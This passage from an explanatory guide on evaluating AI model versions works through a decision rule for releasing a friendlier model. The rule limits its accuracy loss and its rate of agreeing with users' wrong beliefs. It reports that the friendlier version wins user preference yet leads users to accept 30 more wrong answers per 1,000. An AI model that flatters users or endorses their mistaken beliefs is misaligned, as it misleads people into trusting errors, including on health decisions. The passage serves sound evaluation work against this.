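The developer should fix the decision rule before seeing any results. In this example, a new version passes only if it meets three conditions, even at the unfavourable end of each margin of error:

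- Its accuracy is no more than 2 points lower.
- It agrees with wrong user beliefs no more than 2 points more often.
- Its score is no more than 25 points lower.

Users' preferences count only in choosing between versions that pass.

Users like the friendlier version better, but it fails all three conditions. Per 1,000 questions, they accept 46 more of its right answers but also 30 more of its wrong ones. About 12 of those 30 arise because it makes more mistakes, and the other 18 because users are more willing to accept a mistake. A developer who tested only accuracy might have dismissed the 3-point loss, and one who looked only at preferences would have released the version, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

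For the revised version, the developer removes the routine praise, keeps the sympathy and corrects the training examples in which a warning had turned into a suggestion. Fewer people prefer this version than preferred the friendlier one, but it passes. The margins of error are about 1.5 points for accuracy and for agreement with wrong beliefs, and about 50 points for the change in score if a user's decisions on different questions have a correlation of 0.2. At worst, the revised version is about 1.5 points less accurate, agrees with wrong beliefs about 1.5 points more often and scores 10 points lower, all within the limits.

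The other two conditions are still needed because the score averages over typical questions, which gives little weight to users who arrive with a wrong belief. The score also counts only what people accept, so it misses cases where the assistant's agreement can make someone more confident in a mistake without changing their decision.

The result also depends on h. The friendlier version gains about 1.5 accepted right answers for every additional accepted wrong one, so it scores higher than the current version when h is below about 1.5. For an assistant that recommends films, h might be 1, and the developer could reasonably loosen the limits on accuracy and agreement too. The same personality might therefore be acceptable in a film recommender but not in an assistant that helps people choose painkillers.
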